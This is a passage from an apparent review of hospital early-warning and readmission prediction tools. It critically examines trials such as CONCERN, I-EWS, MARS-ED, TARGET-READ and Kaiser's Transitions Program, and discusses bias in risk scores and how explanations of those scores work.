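CONCERN's trial was about a hundred times larger. It ran for a year in each of the two health systems that had developed the software, each with one academic and one community hospital. The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help and did not add a response team. Rossetti and colleagues recorded how each stay ended or, if something went wrong first, which event came first:

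| First event | With icon (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
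| Discharge alive | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | 1.107 (1.089 to 1.126) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, counting only patients who are still in hospital and have not yet had the event. The ratios here mean that, at any given moment, patients on units with the icon were about 36% less likely to die than patients on units without it, and about 25% more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly.

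The two death rates differ by 0.40 percentage points, which gives a number needed to treat of about 250 (1 / 0.0040), the figure in NEJM Journal Watch. The units with the icon therefore had about one fewer death for every 250 stays, or 4 per 1,000. Kaiser estimated 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 across all its ward patients, but it had also hired remote nurses and dedicated response nurses, so it would be remarkable if an icon that staff could ignore did slightly better.

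The icon made no detectable difference to readmissions. About 8% of stays in each group led to an unplanned return within 30 days (2,544 and 2,234 readmissions; odds ratio 0.986, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.047), counting only returns to the same health system. CONCERN predicts the next 24 hours in hospital, so there was little reason to expect a benefit after discharge. The result is still somewhat reassuring, because patients on the units with the icon went home sooner without returning more often.

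The size of the reduction in length of stay is unclear. Rossetti and colleagues report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the adjusted rate ratio given alongside that figure, 0.914, means a reduction of 8.6%. The estimated average stays, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, also give 8.6%, and the unadjusted ratio of 0.906 gives 9.4%. The safer figure is therefore 8.6%, or about 15 hours.

Even this may be too high. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group had 9, and patients in intensive care tend to stay longer. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care when they analysed deaths, but not when they calculated the rate ratio for length of stay.

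### Which deaths the trial counted

The events in the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay appears only once. If a patient developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday, the table counts the stay as sepsis and omits the death. The 181 and 265 deaths therefore include only patients who had no earlier arrest, sepsis or unexpected transfer. Rossetti and colleagues' 2024 report of the trial does not give total deaths.

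This matters because the icon may have led staff to move patients to intensive care sooner. A patient who would have died on the ward might instead have died in intensive care, which would move the stay from the first row of the table to the fourth without preventing the death.

Earlier transfers to intensive care probably explain only part of the difference in deaths. By a rough calculation, the units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers as first events at the usual-care rates. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 extra patients had later died, they would account for less than half of the difference. The adjusted hazard ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers. Even then, transfers could explain the whole difference only if every extra patient had died, and many patients survive intensive care.

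Deaths after any of the three non-fatal events could also change the difference in mortality. About 2,090 stays in each group had one of these events first. If 15% of those patients later died in each group, the total death rates would be 1.5% with the icon and 2.1% without it. The relative reduction would shrink from roughly 40% on the raw counts to 28%, but the absolute difference would grow. The benefit would disappear if about 24% of these patients died on the units with the icon, compared with 15% on the others.

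The trial also excluded patients with orders against resuscitation or intubation, or for comfort care only, if a doctor had entered the order before any of the trial's events. Bias from this exclusion is harder to rule out. A red icon might prompt a doctor to talk to a very sick patient about dying. If the patient then chose not to be resuscitated and died two days later, the trial would exclude that stay. The 133 missing deaths are only 0.4% of the stays with the icon, so a small rise in such conversations could produce much of the effect. The evaluation of CHARTwatch in Toronto had a similar weakness, since it counted only non-palliative deaths.

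The trial's main result seems to leave out most of the deaths that the researchers originally expected, possibly because of these rules. The expected rate in the 2021 protocol, based on hospital statistics, was about 37.5 deaths per 10,000 days in hospital. The usual-care group had 265 deaths in roughly 200,000 days, or about 13 per 10,000. A count of deaths from any cause among all patients on the 74 units, whatever their resuscitation orders, would be much more convincing.

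### Changes to the plan

The protocol called for 86 units, a series of updated models, and a final phase in which the software would keep running but the icons would disappear. The trial did not include this final phase. It would have provided a second test of the icons, because deaths should have risen again if the icons had been preventing them.

Rossetti and colleagues had planned to compare outcomes unit by unit, but too many patients moved between units, so they analysed individual stays instead, according to the supplement to the version of *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. They kept one version of the model throughout because an interim check at the first health system showed no need for an update.

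These reasons are sensible, but readers cannot verify all of the plan. The protocol appeared in December 2021, two months after the first health system finished its year. The supplement describes the outcomes and eligibility rules as unchanged, but the protocol does not list sepsis as an outcome and excludes only hospice and palliative care patients. Death and length of stay were the main outcomes from the start, so the change affects the sepsis result more than the main result.

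The sepsis result is also less robust than the result for deaths. Before adjustment, patients on the units with the icon had an 18% lower risk of sepsis. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences reduced the difference to 7.5%. For deaths, the same adjustments barely changed the hazard ratio, from 0.636 to 0.644.

The first health system ran the trial from October 2020 to October 2021 and the second from October 2021 to October 2022, when the pandemic was at a different stage. This difference alone does not bias the comparison, because each system had its own usual-care units in the same year. But with only 74 units, chance could still have made the groups unequal. If a hospital put its COVID-19 patients on two or three units and most of those were assigned to usual care, the icon would have looked more effective than it was. Patients in the usual-care group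 did have slightly more chronic illness, with an average Charlson index score of 3.5 against 3.1.

The published confidence interval may not fully reflect this uncertainty. The standard error of a hazard ratio's logarithm is roughly:

√(1/181 + 1/265) ≈ 0.096

This formula ignores the units and gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.78, the same as the published one. Rossetti and colleagues write that they accounted for clustering in every analysis, but this seems to have barely widened the interval. With the design effect of 1.8 from the earlier example, the interval would be about 0.50 to 0.83. That still excludes 1, the value for no effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

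### How the researchers explain the result

Rossetti and colleagues treat the extra transfers as part of the benefit. They argue that staff who see the icon can move a patient to intensive care before vital signs become alarming, while treatment can still help.

In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti also attributes faster treatment to "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". The main evidence for this in the trial report is earlier research in which, according to the report, CONCERN gave 42 hours more warning than other systems. According to the protocol, that comparison was with the Modified Early Warning Score, one of the weaker scores in the Yale study.

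Kollef and colleagues had also called intensive care a possible "soft landing" for a flagged patient, and suggested that future trials count deaths from any cause within 30 days rather than transfers. A study that counted transfers as harm, as Stanford's did, could have recorded the change in care seen in CONCERN as a failure.

The explanation is plausible, but evidence that doctors acted sooner on the units with the icon would strengthen it. The death rate probably fell on those units, although the true reduction may be well below 36%.

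### Letting nurses change the score

A Danish trial in eight hospitals compared the standard National Early Warning Score with an individual version that gave nurses' judgement a more direct role. After each set of readings, nurses using the individual version reconsidered the total. They could add up to 6 points or subtract up to 4, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS)*. Four hospitals were randomly assigned to use the individual score first, and all eight switched after six and a half months. The researchers excluded the weeks around each change, when staff were getting used to the new routine.

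The aim was to reduce staff workload without increasing deaths. Nurses could lower the score of a patient with chronic lung disease whose readings were always abnormal, and so check that patient less often. The researchers therefore ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. They set the margin at half a percentage point in the share of patients who died within 30 days.

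Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, report on 90,964 admissions. Within 30 days, 4.6% of patients with the individual score and 4.3% of those with the standard one had died. The estimated difference was 0.22 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.48. This was just inside the margin, so the trial met its target, but most of the interval corresponds to more deaths with the individual score. Among surgical patients, mortality was higher with the individual score, and the researchers advise caution in that group.

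Nurses saved very little work. They scored each patient an average of 3.10 times a day instead of 3.14, or about one fewer scoring per patient every 25 days. That saving seems too small to justify even a small risk of extra deaths.

The Danish trial shows that adding nurses' judgement to a score does not reliably reduce deaths. This is consistent with CONCERN's result, because both groups in the Danish trial had an early warning system and the trial tested only the nurse's adjustment. CONCERN mainly draws attention to patients who worry their nurses, whereas nurses in the Danish trial could also lower a patient's score.

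### A good score that changed one plan

The MARS-ED trial tested whether doctors would use an accurate score if they saw it when making decisions. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes the results from an emergency department in Maastricht, the Netherlands. The score, RISKINDEX, uses routine blood tests, age and sex to predict death within 31 days. Researchers randomised 1,303 individual patients. For 644 of them, the doctor saw the score after examining the patient and making a first plan.

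The software's score ranked these patients by risk better than the doctors did. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' answers to three questions about how ill the patient seemed, and 0.65 to 0.75 for NEWS and two other standard scores. However, the software changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients. Each group had 45 deaths, and admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar.

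The score was higher than the doctors expected in 27% of cases and lower in 25%. But a raised risk of death within a month does not suggest a particular drug or test, and these doctors had just examined the patient and could see the same blood results. The subgroup of doctors whom the researchers asked rated the score's added value as low.

MARS-ED is better evidence about scores used as a second opinion than about ward alerts, which may help more because they can reach a doctor who is not thinking about the patient. The trial was also run at only one hospital and was too small to detect most differences in patients' outcomes.

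### Sepsis alerts and pooled reviews

Some trials have tested alerts for sepsis alone. Critical Care Reviews describes SCREEN, in which wards at five Saudi hospitals switched on a sepsis alert in stages between 2019 and 2021. The alert was based on qSOFA, a simple bedside score. In this stepped-wedge design, researchers randomise the order in which wards start, which avoids the doubt raised by the order of launches at Kaiser. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days.

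The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis software in emergency departments had measured the effect on care or patients. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. An advantage of sepsis alerts is that staff know which treatment to start.

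Reviews of general early warning scores are less encouraging. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarised 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. The randomised evidence showed no clear fall in unplanned intensive care admissions, no consistent fall in cardiac arrests and little or no effect on length of stay. One pooled analysis found fewer unexpected deaths, but it drew mostly on non-randomised studies.

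Pospíšil and colleagues last searched for reviews in May 2025, a month after the CONCERN trial appeared in *Nature Medicine*, so their conclusions probably do not reflect it. Those conclusions are also mostly about points scores such as NEWS. The evidence from poorer countries is even more limited. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* found five studies that measured deaths, and none showed a significant difference.

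### Explanations in the trials

None of these trials randomised whether alerts came with an explanation. CONCERN came closest, because staff could open a screen showing the factors behind the score. They could also click on a factor to see the patient's data, follow the score over the past 72 hours and compare it with other patients' scores. The usual-care units had neither the icon nor the screen, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

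Rossetti and colleagues think the explanations helped. A doctor who expects deterioration to appear in the vital signs may doubt a nurse who is worried about a patient with normal readings, and a list of what the nurse has been doing could persuade the doctor to act. Clinicians in the developers' focus groups had also said that explanations were important to them. According to the protocol, this was one reason the team first chose logistic regression. However, the trial report describes a model built from boosted trees, whose predictions are harder to explain.

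The protocol included a plan to measure clinicians' use of the software from its log files, which could show how often they opened the list of factors. If few did, the explanations contributed little to the lower death rate on the units with the icon, since most staff would have seen only a coloured circle.

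## Readmission prediction: accuracy and the programmes it guides

Hospitals can't afford to phone, visit and coach every patient after discharge, so they use readmission scores to choose who gets extra help. This reduces readmissions only if the score identifies patients who would otherwise return and the help keeps some of them out of hospital. Researchers have studied the accuracy of the scores far more than the effect of the help.

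### Accuracy since 2011

In 2011 Devan Kansagara and colleagues reviewed 26 readmission models in *JAMA* and concluded that most predicted poorly. Few used information about patients' social circumstances or how well they coped day to day. Steventon and Billings (2017), in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, cite a later review that found 68 more models in papers published up to 2015. Among 14 models that covered all unplanned readmissions, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.80.

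Clinicians predict readmission no better by themselves. When staff at one medical centre predicted in 2008 which patients would return, doctors had an AUROC of about 0.58, nurses 0.55 and case managers 0.50, which is the same as guessing. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* summarises a study at Parkland Hospital in Dallas that combined clinicians' predictions with a model's and reached 0.70, better than either alone.

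In 2018 a Google-led team under Alvin Rajkomar applied deep learning to the full records, including notes, of 216,221 hospital stays at two US academic medical centres. The neural networks predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.76. The same methods and records gave 0.93 to 0.94 for death in hospital, so the low figure for readmission was probably due more to the difficulty of predicting that outcome than to the software.

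The simple scores are only slightly less accurate. The HOSPITAL score had an AUROC of 0.72 in more than 117,000 patients in four countries, according to *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*. LACE had an AUROC of 0.68 in Canadian records but has done worse elsewhere. The risk of readmission for patients with a LACE score of 10 or more has ranged from about 12% to 47% across studies, according to *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*. Among South African surgical patients in *Using Natural Language Processing in the LACE Index Scoring Tool*, LACE identified 47.7% of unplanned readmissions in general surgery and only 13.7% in trauma surgery. Many trauma patients are young and have no chronic illness or earlier emergency visits, so they get few LACE points unless they stay in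 hospital for a long time.

As with deterioration scores, accuracy varies between hospitals. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested models from one children's hospital at 47 others, and the best model's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80.

### Planned returns

Some recent models appear much more accurate, partly because they predict returns that doctors had already arranged. Po, Huang and colleagues built a model for discharge nurses at a Taiwanese hospital (*Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, 2026). It used only age, sex, length of stay, diagnosis group and discharge destination. On the next year's 21,081 discharges it had an AUROC of 0.816, and 81% of the 951 discharges in its highest risk group were followed by a return within 30 days.

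One of the diagnosis groups, however, consisted of planned admissions or discharges. It made up 11% of the discharges but 41% of the returns, many of them presumably for scheduled treatment. After the researchers removed this group and refitted the model, the AUROC fell to 0.726. A nurse has no reason to prevent a scheduled return, so the lower figure better reflects the model's usefulness, although some of the remaining returns may also have been planned.

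The same problem may affect a much larger Mayo Clinic study, *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used up to 277 inputs to predict readmission after 617,841 discharges from 19 hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.796 at 30 days. They counted a patient's first return to a Mayo hospital and did not state that they had excluded planned returns. Discharge destination was among the strongest predictors, which could partly reflect planned moves between facilities.

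### Language models and clinical notes

Researchers have also asked language models to predict readmission. *MedJev* (2026), a benchmark of medical decisions, gives the example of a fictional 72-year-old man with heart failure who has been in hospital three times in the past year. The model receives a summary of his record, including his diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and must predict whether he will be readmitted within 30 days. Here too, any new admission counts as a readmission.

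There is little evidence so far that using clinical notes makes predictions much more accurate. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) used a public set of US hospital records and reported an AUROC of 0.743 without notes, about the same as methods that use them. Kotula and colleagues found a similar result for deterioration.

*Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* reports a higher AUROC, 0.845, for a system that combines a language model with structured data. The system identified 79% of readmissions, but only about one in eight of the patients it flagged were readmitted. That is still three times the 4% rate among all patients in the data. Language models used alone, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified fewer than 30% of readmissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet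 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

### Why readmission is harder to predict

Data from a hospital stay may add little to predictions of readmission. Patients about to go to intensive care often have abnormal vital signs already, whereas at discharge a doctor has judged the patient well enough to leave, and the problem that will bring them back may not have started. In *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, a logistic regression using what staff knew at admission had an AUROC of 0.645. Adding the length of stay, later vital signs and hospital infections raised it by only 0.014.

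Readmission models also predict further ahead, 30 days rather than 12 to 48 hours. In the Mayo records, 68% of the readmissions happened in the first 14 days. Alkayali and colleagues also predicted returns for each part of the month separately, among patients who were still alive and at home when that part began. Of the 5% with the highest predicted risk for the first week, 58% came back during that week. The equivalent figures were 16% for the second week and 13% for days 22 to 30. The researchers suggest recalculating the risk after discharge, since a planner can't tell from the discharge score who will need help in the third week.

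Many causes of readmission are missing from the patient record. Steventon and Billings describe interviews with patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York whom a model had identified as likely to return within a year. Of these patients, 60% were homeless or in precarious housing, 52% lived alone and 70% had a moderate or high-risk substance problem. The model predicted well without any of this information, probably because past admissions were partly a proxy for it. But a planner who saw only past admissions would not know that a patient was homeless.

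Adding social information doesn't always raise accuracy. In *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery*, the best model for readmission within 90 days had an AUROC of 0.646 without social factors and 0.635 with them. The confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss. Patients who have planned spine surgery may also have more stable lives than those at Bellevue.

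Finally, a readmission depends on somebody's decision to admit the patient. Suppose two people with heart failure become equally breathless ten days after discharge. One sees a doctor at a clinic that afternoon and has their diuretic dose doubled. The other can't get an appointment, goes to an emergency department and is admitted because nobody is at home to watch them overnight. A model trained on these records has to predict readmission for only the second patient, although both have the same illness.

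### Equal risk and unequal benefit

Even a perfect risk score would not tell a planner whom to help. The benefit of a programme to a patient is:

benefit = risk of readmission without help − risk of readmission with help

The following invented patients show the difference:

| Patient | Risk without help | Risk with help | Readmissions prevented per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, confused about new tablets | 30% | 20% | 10 |
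| Advanced cancer, with complications that need hospital care | 30% | 29% | 1 |
| Pneumonia, no follow-up appointment | 12% | 7% | 5 |

The heart failure patient and the cancer patient have the same risk of readmission, but a nurse who explains the tablets can help the heart failure patient ten times as much. A programme that takes everyone with a risk above 25% would also leave out the pneumonia patient, who would benefit more than the cancer patient.

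Steventon and Billings call a patient's capacity to benefit "impactibility". Their example is a man with diabetes, advanced heart failure and an alcohol problem who keeps refusing treatment for his drinking. A model would easily identify him as high-risk, but a programme that depended on that treatment could do little for him.

Doctors may take this into account when they choose patients. In a German study that Steventon and Billings describe, 14 primary care doctors picked 233 patients for a future care programme. Only 30 of them were in the top tenth of risk according to a model. Of the 311 patients whom the model selected, 49% later went into hospital, compared with 28% of the doctors' choices. But 10% of the model's patients died within a year, compared with 2% of the doctors', and the doctors' patients had more often joined such programmes before. Nobody tested whether the doctors' patients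 benefited more.

### Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program

The largest evaluation of a programme guided by a readmission score covers Kaiser Permanente's Northern California hospitals. Software estimates each patient's risk of readmission or death within 30 days and automatically assigns those above 25% to the Transitions Program. Nurses and social workers check on these patients by phone for 30 days, review their medicines and arrange follow-up, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Calling patients after a hospital stay gets results*.

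Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (2021), analysed 1.54 million admissions from June 2010 to December 2018. The readmission-prevention programme included 80,424 patients, about a fifth of those discharged after it began. Using a difference-in-differences analysis, they found that readmissions fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or one readmission avoided for every 40 patients. They found no change in deaths after discharge.

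The researchers also compared patients just above and just below the 25% threshold, the same design that Stanford used for its deterioration alert. In this analysis, readmissions fell by 2.7 percentage points (2.2 to 3.2). Deaths fell by 0.7 points, but the interval ran from 1.4 almost to zero. The two methods have different weaknesses and both found a fall in readmissions, which makes that result fairly convincing. The size of the fall is less certain, because the difference-in-differences analysis also gave an odds ratio of 0.91, which would lower a 25% risk by only about 1.7 points.

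A similar programme in Kaiser's southern region did not do as well. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) covered 26,128 patients and found no link between the programme as a whole and readmission within 30 days. Patients who saw a doctor or nurse practitioner within a week had a slightly lower risk, but those well enough to travel to a clinic may have been less likely to be readmitted anyway.

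### Choosing patients by predicted benefit

Kaiser's researchers then tried to predict how much patients would benefit from the programme instead of their risk of readmission. *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning* used records from before and after the programme's launch to estimate how much it would change each patient's chance of being readmitted.

For daily use, the team built a simpler version from two logistic regressions. The team fitted one to data from patients discharged before the programme reached their hospital, and the other to data from patients discharged afterwards. Both estimate a new patient's risk, and the difference between the two estimates is the predicted benefit. This works only if no other change between the two periods affected some patients more than others. The team made such a change less likely by using only data from about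 300 days on either side of the launch.

Escobar, Flagg and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, tested this score in a randomised trial at 19 hospitals from May to December 2022. The 9,959 patients had a risk below 25%, so they would not normally have been offered the programme, but the new score predicted that they would benefit. Half were offered it. The readmission rate was 7.7% in that group and 8.2% with usual care, a relative risk of 0.94 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07).

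The trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers designed it to detect a 10% relative reduction, but at a readmission rate of 8.2%, detecting a reduction that small would take more than 30,000 patients by the standard calculation. Many patients also declined the programme, and case managers closed some referrals because the patient already had home nursing or was drinking heavily. All patients in the trial had a high predicted benefit, so it could not show whether choosing patients by predicted benefit works better than choosing them by risk.

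Escobar and colleagues also place some weight on a comparison over time, in which readmissions were 97% of the expected number before the trial, 79% during it and 81% afterwards. The programme can't explain most of that fall. The two randomised groups differed by only about 6%, so readmissions must have fallen almost as much among patients who did not get the programme.

Before the trial, case managers had picked some low-risk patients for the programme by hand. Of these, 12.5% were readmitted or died, compared with 9.9% of those not picked, and adjustment did not remove the difference. This comparison misleadingly makes the programme look harmful, probably because the case managers had chosen people they were worried about.

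### TARGET-READ and other tests

TARGET-READ, a randomised trial at four Swiss hospitals, used a shortened HOSPITAL score to choose patients. It enrolled 1,386 medical patients with at least 4 points (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*). Half of them received the intervention. Before discharge, a nurse checked their medicines, spent 15 minutes teaching them about their illnesses and planned a visit to their own doctor within a week. The nurse phoned them about 3 and 14 days after discharge.

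| Within 30 days | Programme (692 patients) | Usual care (694 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned readmission or death | 21.0% | 19.3% |
| Unplanned readmission | 19.3% | 18.1% |
| Death | 4.6% | 2.6% |

The main difference, in the first row, was not statistically significant. The difference in deaths was significant (P = 0.04), but it may be due to chance, because there were only 50 deaths and the researchers compared many outcomes. A nurse's phone call is unlikely to cause a death, although it could give a patient false reassurance.

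Donzé and colleagues had hoped for a 25% reduction in readmissions or deaths. They cite estimates that 30% of readmissions are preventable and about 50% potentially preventable. On the lower estimate, the programme would have had to prevent about five in six of the preventable readmissions to cut all readmissions by 25%.

The programme may also have changed too little. By day 14, 89% of the patients whom the nurses reached had seen their own doctor, but patients with usual care saw their doctors just as often. The nurses corrected medication errors for 34% of their patients, but these may not have been the problems that lead to readmission.

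Robert Wachter argued in an editorial on the trial that being able to predict an event does not mean anyone can prevent it, according to Health IT Answers' *Lessons About Clinical AI* (2023). TARGET-READ supports this for the one package of help it tested. It doesn't show that the HOSPITAL score chose the wrong patients, because the trial gave no help to anyone with a low score.

*Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, a trial in Singapore, enrolled 840 patients who were even more likely to return to hospital. They had a LACE score of at least 10 and two or more unscheduled readmissions in the previous 90 days. Patients liked the programme, but it did not significantly reduce readmissions. The researchers concluded that help starting after discharge has little or no effect on people with such complex illnesses.

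*Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* (2019) describes a health system that ran randomised tests of its routine services and found that phone calls after discharge made no difference to readmissions. The health system also found that its community health worker programme had been selecting patients who were unlikely to benefit.

Non-randomised studies have been more encouraging. At a public teaching hospital in the United States, software ranked heart failure patients by risk every day, and those at highest risk received intensive help. Amarasingham, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions*, found that readmissions fell for heart failure but not for pneumonia or heart attack, which the programme did not cover. A general improvement at the hospital is therefore a less likely explanation.

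*An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* reports that the readmission rate for chronic lung disease at a Houston hospital fell from 8.6% to 6.2% after staff began using a risk app and a care plan. Almost all of the fall was in the high-risk group. The study had no comparison hospital, and many other things could have changed during the three and a half years measured after staff began using the app and plan.

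*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* cites a meta-analysis which estimated that readmission programmes reduce readmissions by 18% on average. The trials in Switzerland and Singapore suggest that a hospital shouldn't count on a reduction of that size among patients it selects by risk alone.

### Penalties and deaths

*Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* estimates that US adults have 3.8 million readmissions a year, costing about $15,200 each. The federal penalties described earlier give hospitals a further reason to buy scores and run programmes. They also create a risk, because a hospital can lower its readmission rate by keeping out patients who need to come back, and a patient who dies at home without returning does not count as a readmission.

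Two studies from 2018 disagree about whether this happened. In *JAMA*, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues reported on about 8 million Medicare hospital stays. After the penalty programme was announced, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. The increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, which would be expected if hospitals were turning people away.

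Rohan Khera and colleagues studied the same three conditions in *JAMA Network Open* and found no such turning point. Deaths among heart failure patients after discharge were already rising before the programme, and the trend did not change when the government announced the programme or when the penalties began. The dispute is therefore largely about how to estimate the trend before the programme.

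The result also depends on when the count of deaths starts. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission. If hospitals had begun sending dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, fewer deaths would have occurred in hospital and more in the weeks after discharge, with no change in the total. The evidence neither establishes nor rules out that the penalties caused deaths. Any evaluation of a readmission programme should therefore count deaths as well, as the Kaiser and Swiss studies did.

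### Past care and unmet need

Most readmission scores use a patient's past visits and admissions as a sign of future need. This can underestimate the needs of people who have had trouble getting care. The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm predicted future health care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

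HOSPITAL has a similar weakness, although that algorithm did not predict readmissions. Someone who stayed at home with chest pain last winter because they feared the bill has one fewer admission and may get a lower score. LACE can err in the other direction, since people without a regular doctor may go to emergency departments more often, which raises their score. The direction of the bias has to be measured for each score and each group of patients.

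The outcome data can also be biased. If poorer patients are less able to return to hospital, a model trained on readmissions will rate them as low risk. The Mayo and Taiwanese studies also counted only returns to their own hospitals, so patients readmitted elsewhere were counted as not readmitted.

Few studies report accuracy for separate groups in enough detail to find such problems. Po and colleagues reported it by age, sex, diagnosis and discharge destination. Their model's AUROC was 0.861 for patients under 65 and 0.751 for older patients. It was 0.825 for patients going home but 0.539 for those going to a care facility, so the score would be almost useless to a nurse planning a discharge to a care facility.

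Research on social risks can leave out the people most affected by them. *Prospective evaluation of social risks, physical function, and cognitive function* tested whether these factors help predict readmission at three Kaiser hospitals. The study recruited only English speakers who did not have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and excluded anyone with dementia.

Choosing patients by predicted benefit can be unfair, because a programme that favours people who keep appointments and answer the phone will tend to pass over those with unstable housing or an addiction. Their predicted benefit may be low only because the programme offers the wrong kind of help. Steventon and Billings see an advantage in using scores here, because software can check everyone in a population and may find people in deprived areas whom clinicians have missed.

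### The explanation a discharge planner needs

A list of the inputs behind a score is of limited use to a planner, who can't change inputs such as past admissions. The planner needs to know which problems are likely to bring the patient back, which of them someone can fix before or soon after discharge, and how much each kind of help would lower the risk. A standard risk model doesn't estimate that reduction. Kaiser's benefit score does, but only for one programme as a whole, so a planner can't use it to decide whether the patient needs a pharmacist or a lift to the clinic.

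A Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, came closest to offering such an explanation. From September 2018 it used a tool from Jvion that combined health records with outside data on patients' social circumstances, some of it available only at neighbourhood level. Each morning the tool produced a report on every high-risk patient. The report listed the patient's risk factors and gave suggestions from a set of 26, such as a physical therapy referral or a plan for monitoring weight. Staff marked these patients with a purple dot on the ward's whiteboard and discussed the suggestions at a daily meeting.

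Readmissions at La Crosse fell to 8.1%, from 11.4% in the same six months of the previous year. At three other hospitals in the region they fell from 9.3% to 8.8%, so the reduction at La Crosse was 2.8 points larger. Part of this difference could be a return to normal after a bad year, since La Crosse started with a higher rate than the combined rate of the other three hospitals.

The published figures also conflict. The tool labelled 611 of the pilot's 2,460 stays as high-risk, and the reported readmission rate in that group was 34%, or about 208 readmissions. However, a rate of 8.1% for all stays implies only about 199 readmissions in total. The researchers may have counted the high-risk group differently in different places, but the size of the reduction remains in doubt until the figures are reconciled.

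Staff thought little of the tool's suggestions, saying they were often the same for very different patients and sometimes inappropriate. The researchers came to believe that the purple dot was the most useful part because it prompted nurses, doctors and planners to talk about the patient. They couldn't confirm this because the hospital introduced the score, the risk factors and the suggestions together.

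None of the other programmes tested explanations either. Kaiser's software assigned patients to the Transitions Program automatically, and the Swiss nurses used the HOSPITAL score only to decide who could join the trial. The nurses then gave every patient in the programme group the same package, whether the score came from low sodium, cancer or repeated earlier admissions.

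## How a risk score is explained and how explanations are checked

RWJBarnabas texts its response team the main reason for each alert, and Epic's readmission model lists the inputs that contributed most. How software finds these reasons depends on the model. NEWS2 is interpretable, meaning that a person can read its calculation directly. Nobody can read eCART's boosted trees this way, so the reasons for an eCART score have to come from a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built.

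Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by ranking inputs by their influence across all patients. Hospitals need this when choosing software. A local explanation covers one prediction for one patient, which is what a nurse needs after receiving an alert. Breathing rate is among the most important inputs to eCART overall, but a particular patient may have a high score because of low blood pressure.

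### An attribution worked by hand

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input a number for how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk. It always compares the patient with a reference. Take an invented logistic regression and a reference patient with normal readings, whose log-odds of deterioration are −4.0, a risk of 1.8%. The patient in question is breathing faster, has a faster pulse and is on oxygen. The second column of numbers explains the same prediction, but with a reference patient who is already on oxygen:

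| | Reference not on oxygen | Reference on oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patient's log-odds | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| Faster breathing | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Faster pulse | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Oxygen | +0.5 | 0 |
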